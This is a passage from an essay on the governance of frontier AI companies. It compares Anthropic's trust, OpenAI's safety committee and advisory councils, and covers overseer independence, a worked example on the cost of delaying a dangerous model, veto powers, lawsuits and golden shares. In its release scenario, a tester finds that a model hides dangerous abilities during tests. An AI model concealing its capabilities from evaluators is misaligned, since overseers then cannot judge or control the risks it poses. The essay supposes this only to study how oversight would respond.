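Letting outsiders choose a guardian body's members would probably help most, because members who owe the managers nothing are more likely to insist on everything else they need. German employees choose their worker directors, but unborn people can't choose anyone, so courts, universities or public officials would have to do it for them. The members could then come to depend on whoever chose them. Welsh ministers, for example, choose the commissioner who reviews their own government.

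Having several outside bodies choose the trustees reduces this risk. If five bodies each filled one seat on a trust, a company would have to win over three of them to get a friendly majority. Some of the five might choose badly or reward a political ally, so the trust's rules should specify what experience a trustee needs.

A guardian body's own staff and lawyers would cost very little by the standards of these companies. If the SSC had twenty analysts and lawyers who cost $500,000 each, the total would be $10 million, or 1 per cent of what the OpenAI Foundation expected to invest in the year from March 2026. The Foundation could pay that without asking the company for money. Anthropic's Trust has no such wealth, because its shares carry no claim on profits, so it would need a guaranteed budget or an endowment like the one Meta gave its Oversight Board. Staff might hope for jobs at the company,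 so a cooling-off period should also cover them.

Anthropic's lawyers defend the trustees' one-year terms by arguing that trustees should frequently re-evaluate each other. That aim is reasonable, but a power to remove a trustee for serious neglect would achieve most of it. Five trustees could then serve single five-year terms, with one leaving each year. None would have to worry about reappointment, and managers would have only one regular chance a year to influence the choice of a trustee. However, a mediocre trustee would stay for five years. A trustee who can't be reappointed may also start thinking about the next job, which makes the cooling-off period more important.

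The easiest remedy is for trustees to publish their reasons. They could explain why they chose each director, whether the company objected and what information it refused to give them. They could leave out security secrets or publish them later. The Trust's commentary at the end of Anthropic's yearly public benefit report would be a natural place for this. Publishing reasons can't replace the other remedies, because the reasons can be bland and a body that depends on the managers may write what the managers would like to read. But it would give outsiders some of the records they need to tell capture from honest agreement.

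### Knowledge without loyalty

A serious argument for closeness is that overseers who know the managers well understand the company better. Anthropic's lawyers designed the Trust to have "a close working relationship" with the company as well as a degree of independence. Managers report problems early to people they trust, but may give an overseer they regard as an opponent only documents that lawyers have checked. A trustee who doesn't understand how a model works could also demand useless precautions and miss the ones that matter.

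All of this supports giving overseers good access to the company, but not letting managers help choose them, pay for their advice or hire them afterwards. Germany's worker directors include machinists and engineers who know their company from the inside, and managers have no say in their election. Managers will be somewhat less candid with overseers they did not choose, and a right to documents can't make them speak freely. That loss seems worth accepting when the managers may be wrong about something that could hurt a great many people.

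At OpenAI, Christiano observes the company's board without a vote, according to Stokel-Walker, so he can learn much of what its directors know without taking on their duties to the company. But most of those directors also help elect the Foundation's directors, so he still needs their support to keep his seat.

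## Whether a proxy can outweigh investors over a dangerous AI model

Investors and the public can disagree about delaying a dangerous model even when they agree on how dangerous it is. Suppose an AI company is worth $1 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), and is about to release a model that could cause a catastrophe. Delaying the release for more safety work would cost the company $10 billion and lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points.

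Suppose delaying the model would cost investors $10 billion and lower the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. If the catastrophe would wipe out the company's $1 trillion value, the delay saves investors an expected $1 billion, so they refuse it. If the catastrophe would also do $50 trillion of harm to everyone else, which is less than half of what the world produces in a year, the delay is worth an expected $50 billion to outsiders. They would accept it even if they had to pay the $10 billion themselves.

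The example assumes that everyone accepts the same figures, that investors care only about the value of this one company, and that outsiders lose nothing by waiting. Nobody can measure such a risk to a tenth of a percentage point. Real investors would suffer in a catastrophe like anyone else, and a pension fund with shares in thousands of companies would lose far more than its stake in this one, so it might favour the delay. Some outsiders might oppose it, for instance if the model would speed up research on a disease they have.

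Investors would accept the delay if it cut the risk by more than 1 percentage point, because it would save them more than $10 billion. For investors and outsiders together, the delay is worth its cost if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.02 points. Outsiders most need a proxy who can overrule investors when the reduction falls between those two figures, because investors would then refuse a delay that would leave people better off overall.

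### From a tester's discovery to a halt

Suppose a tester discovers on Monday that a model due for release on Friday can hide dangerous abilities during tests. The managers think the risk is small and want to go ahead.

An advisory council like Axon's would learn that a model was dangerous only if the managers told it. Its members could object the same day, but the chief executive could release the model anyway, and the members could then do little except resign.

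At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group would assess the risk and recommend safeguards. Sam Altman or someone he designates would then decide whether to release the model, according to Stokel-Walker. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which has already formally requested two delays, could still halt the release. The attorneys general made it hard for the company to argue that a halt is a commercial matter. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) explains that their definition of "safety and security issues" includes everything the committee does, so the company's directors cannot weigh profits against the committee's decision.

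It is less clear who would decide at Anthropic. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit rule requiring managers to leave such decisions to the board. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects both, so its directors have a good chance of hearing about the problem early. If the managers refused to wait, those directors would need a majority of the board to stop them. If the directors failed to act, the trustees could replace them, but probably not in time.

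| | Advisory council | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's LTBT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who must learn of the danger | The council's members | The SSC | The directors, and the trustees if the directors do nothing |
| Who can stop the release | Only the managers | The SSC | A majority of the board |
| How fast | Advice within days | Within days | Within days, or probably weeks if the trustees must replace directors |
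| Who can reverse the halt | The chief executive | The SSC, or the Foundation's board if it changes the committee's members | A new majority of the board, or founders and employees if they override the Trust |

At all three, the news normally reaches the guardian body through managers who want to release the model. Letting testers contact the guardian body directly would help. A stronger rule would forbid any release until the guardian body had approved it in writing. Managers could still mislead the body by keeping quiet about a problem, but they could no longer release a model just because the body had not objected in time.

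### A veto compared with choosing the directors

A veto works quickly, but it can't make managers take action, such as hiring more safety researchers or improving security. Directors can order both and dismiss a chief executive who refuses, so whoever chooses the directors has more influence in the long run.

The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's shows how a company can get around a veto. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the two companies agreed on an independent board with 11 seats, nine of them held by directors who elected their own successors. Fried and Reiter explain that the board could block uses of the trademark that threatened the brand's integrity, while Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled operations and finance.

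The board says that its objection in 2008 saved a factory in Vermont from closure. In 2021 the board decided not to renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel, because the board objected to sales in the West Bank. Unilever opposed the decision and, the next year, gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently in both Israel and the West Bank.

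An AI company could get around a veto in a similar way. If the SSC halted a model, managers might release a slightly altered version or use the original inside the company. A halt should therefore cover close copies and internal use until the guardian body agrees that the danger has passed. The OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, so it has the formal power to dismiss a board that tried to evade the committee. Ben & Jerry's independent directors had no such power over Unilever.

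Fried and Reiter instead take Ben & Jerry's as a warning that guardians may harm investors and also defeat their own mission, and they cite OpenAI's 2023 crisis as another example. In their view, only three companies have given self-appointed guardians power over investors whose interests sharply conflict with the mission, and two of the three have had a public breakdown. The warning is reasonable, but two breakdowns are little evidence, and people still disagree about why OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes.

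The paper appeared in May 2026, when a large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders could still override the Trust. Fried and Reiter considered this override a useful restraint on the trustees and did not expect shareholders to use it "when humanity is actually at risk". That seems right when everyone can see the danger. But in the worked example, the delay prevents a catastrophe only one time in a thousand, and investors could sincerely consider it a waste of $10 billion. They would believe humanity was "actually at risk" only when the risk was much larger, or after the harm had begun.

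### Who can go to court

Directors of a public benefit corporation owe no duty to the people a model might harm, and those people have no standing to enforce the directors' balancing duty. This rule has a practical basis, since almost anyone could claim that a frontier AI model affects them, and many would ask the court for opposite things. But it leaves the public dependent on shareholders to bring a case.

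In Delaware, even shareholders can sue over the balancing duty only if together they own at least 2 per cent of the company. If the company is listed, $2 million worth of shares is enough when that is less than 2 per cent. At OpenAI's valuation in March 2026, 2 per cent was worth about $17 billion. At Anthropic's listing price, $2 million would have bought about 24,000 shares, so a charity worried about AI safety could afford enough shares to sue.

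Winning would be much harder. According to Fried and Reiter, a balancing decision stands if the directors were informed and had no personal conflict, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment" would approve it. A sensible person could defend either choice in the worked example. A court would therefore probably leave the decision to the directors, and would be as unlikely to order a delay as to help investors undo one.

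People already injured by a product can sue under ordinary law. The management scholar Alnoor Ebrahim notes that OpenAI faces claims of negligence and wrongful death. Such lawsuits give a company a reason to prevent ordinary accidents, but they give investors almost no additional reason to fear a catastrophe. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares, and in the worked example the catastrophe has already made those worthless. The remaining $50 trillion of harm would fall on other people, whatever a court decided.

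Fried and Reiter doubted that OpenAI's public enforcers, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, would have the will, resources or political strength to defend the mission. California's lawsuit in November 2026 partly eases that doubt, although it relies on other laws. Ebrahim thinks a change to the mission itself makes it harder to hold the boards responsible for safety. OpenAI used to tell the tax authorities that it would build AI that "safely benefits humanity", but it later dropped the word "safely". The separate safety terms in OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general partly make up for the change.

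### What directors obtained for stakeholders

More than thirty American states have passed constituency statutes, many of them in the 1980s and 1990s. These laws let directors consider employees, suppliers and local communities when deciding whether to sell a company. They make it possible to test whether directors use that freedom to protect people other than shareholders.

In *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2022), Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita examined more than a hundred sales to private equity firms in states with these laws. The buyers often had reason to cut jobs or close offices, and directors could have demanded protection for employees as a condition of the sale. The directors bargained successfully for shareholders, executives and themselves, but obtained very little for anyone else. In a 2020 article on the research, the three scholars concluded that the laws had "utterly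 failed" to produce the benefits their supporters hoped for.

In a later case study, which JD Supra describes, Bebchuk, Kastiel and Anna Toniolo reach a similar conclusion about Twitter's sale to Elon Musk. They argue that the company's leaders ignored its stakeholders despite years of public promises to them, but do not accuse the leaders of breaking the law. Twitter was not a public benefit corporation, and its leaders' duties favoured getting shareholders the highest price.

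The research is strong evidence that permission to protect outsiders achieves little when shareholders choose the directors. It is weaker evidence about public benefit corporations, whose directors have a duty to consider outsiders. Directors also often leave when a company is sold, so they have little reason to worry about employees' goodwill. But a director deciding whether to release a model will usually still be there when the consequences appear.

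Anthropic's trustees gain nothing from a higher share price, so the study's findings about directors don't apply directly to them. But they also gain no more than anyone else from preventing a catastrophe.

### Tallarita's doubts about AI companies

Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor who co-wrote the research on company sales, applied a similar argument to AI after OpenAI's crisis in 2023. AI companies need huge amounts of cash, and he predicted that "even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive". Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) reports his warning that once an AI system became uncontrollable, it would be too late for the board to "pull the plug". He thought good corporate governance could help for a while, but that only governments could manage catastrophic risks in the long term.

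Anthropic's finances give mixed support to the argument about cash. According to Mowshowitz, the company had $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus and took in $3.9 billion more than it spent in the first half of 2026. It could therefore survive an expensive delay. But it had committed about $800 billion to computing power. Investors who can't outvote the founders or the trustees can still refuse to lend money or buy new shares, and they would be most likely to refuse after a halt had reduced the company's income.

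The threat is weaker than it looks if the halt is short. In the worked example, the delay costs 1 per cent of the company's value, which should not frighten away every lender. Tallarita's warning applies much better to a halt lasting years.

His warning about pulling the plug is a good reason to give a guardian body power over training and testing as well as release, rather than to do without one. A new law can take years, and officials may not know what a company is testing until something goes wrong. A guardian body with its own experts could act before a law passed. Bebchuk and Tallarita raise a more serious objection in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*. They fear that companies' promises to look after everyone will weaken the case for laws that protect people. A company should therefore not be able to cite its trustees to escape regulation.

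### Would a halt only help rivals?

If one company halts a model and another soon releases something just as dangerous, the public may gain nothing. Fried and Reiter expect companies without guardians to "rush to seize profitable opportunities" that a more careful company gives up. This happened when other companies developed drones for American schools after Axon paused its own plan.

Competition can make a delay more expensive, since customers may leave, and can reduce or eliminate its benefit, since rivals may recreate some or all of the danger. If rivals recreated four-fifths of the danger during the delay, the delay would lower the risk by only 0.02 percentage points. Its expected value to outsiders would fall from $50 billion to $10 billion, about the same as its cost.

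How much a halt reduces the danger depends partly on whether rivals' models would pose the same danger. If the model is dangerous because it hides its abilities from testers, a competitor's model may not share the flaw, in which case the halt removes most of the risk. If it is dangerous because it can help almost anyone design a weapon, and several other models can already do the same, a halt achieves much less. The company's lead also matters, because a company that is six months ahead can use two months for safety work and still release first.

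A halt may also affect what rivals do. If a guardian body publishes its reasons, leaving out details that would help criminals, it warns other companies and gives regulators some evidence. Rivals might ignore the warning, but their directors would find it harder to say later that nobody could have foreseen the danger.

Anthropic's policy has moved towards the rivalry objection. In February 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fried and Reiter cite, the company said it would no longer pause work on potentially dangerous models if a competitor had released a comparable or better one. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will not act alone to slow the development of the most advanced AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to speed up its own research. These business judgments are understandable, but they are the arguments the trustees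 should be most prepared to question, because a danger that every company recognises can go unaddressed if each waits for the others. The objection is therefore a good argument for rules that cover every company, but a poor one for releasing a model with a flaw that competitors' models don't have.

### Stronger proxies

Governments could give the public a stronger voice by appointing some of a company's directors. Congress tried this in 1962 with Comsat, a private satellite company, where the president appointed three of the fifteen directors. Such directors would see board papers and could warn the public's representatives early, which is an advantage over outside inspectors. But three directors can't outvote the other twelve. The officials who appoint them also answer to today's voters in one country, and may want the company to grow quickly for jobs or tax revenue.

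Another option is to draw directors by lot, much as courts select jurors. Neither the managers nor the government could choose them, and they could not win reappointment by being agreeable. As ordinary members of the public, they would have more reason than investors to worry about harm to outsiders. But they would depend heavily on the company's experts to explain the risks. A randomly chosen jury might be better suited to electing trustees from a list of qualified candidates than to serving as directors, because it could spend several weeks questioning the candidates and would not have to judge a model in an emergency.

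Ebrahim suggests giving an independent charity more of the company. When Health Net, a Californian health insurer, became a for-profit business in 1992, regulators required it to transfer 80 per cent of its equity to a separate nonprofit foundation. Separation would fix OpenAI's overlapping boards, but a larger stake would give the charity a stronger financial reason to avoid delays. In the worked example, a foundation with 80 per cent of the shares would lose $8 billion from the delay.

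A golden share, which lets a government veto certain company decisions but gives it no claim on profits, would make the biggest difference in an emergency. The American government took one in U.S. Steel in 2025 and can use it to block decisions such as moving the headquarters or sending jobs abroad. A similar share in an AI company could cover the training and release of models above a set level of danger, with a right to inspect them first. As a shareholder, the government would lose nothing from the $10 billion delay, and neither founders nor investors could cancel its power.

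Legislators could require the same share in every frontier AI company in the country, which would deal with domestic rivals but not foreign ones. It would also give the holder a great deal of power. An independent regulator with its own testers would probably be a better holder than a minister, who might want the model for the armed forces and have as much reason as any investor to release it.
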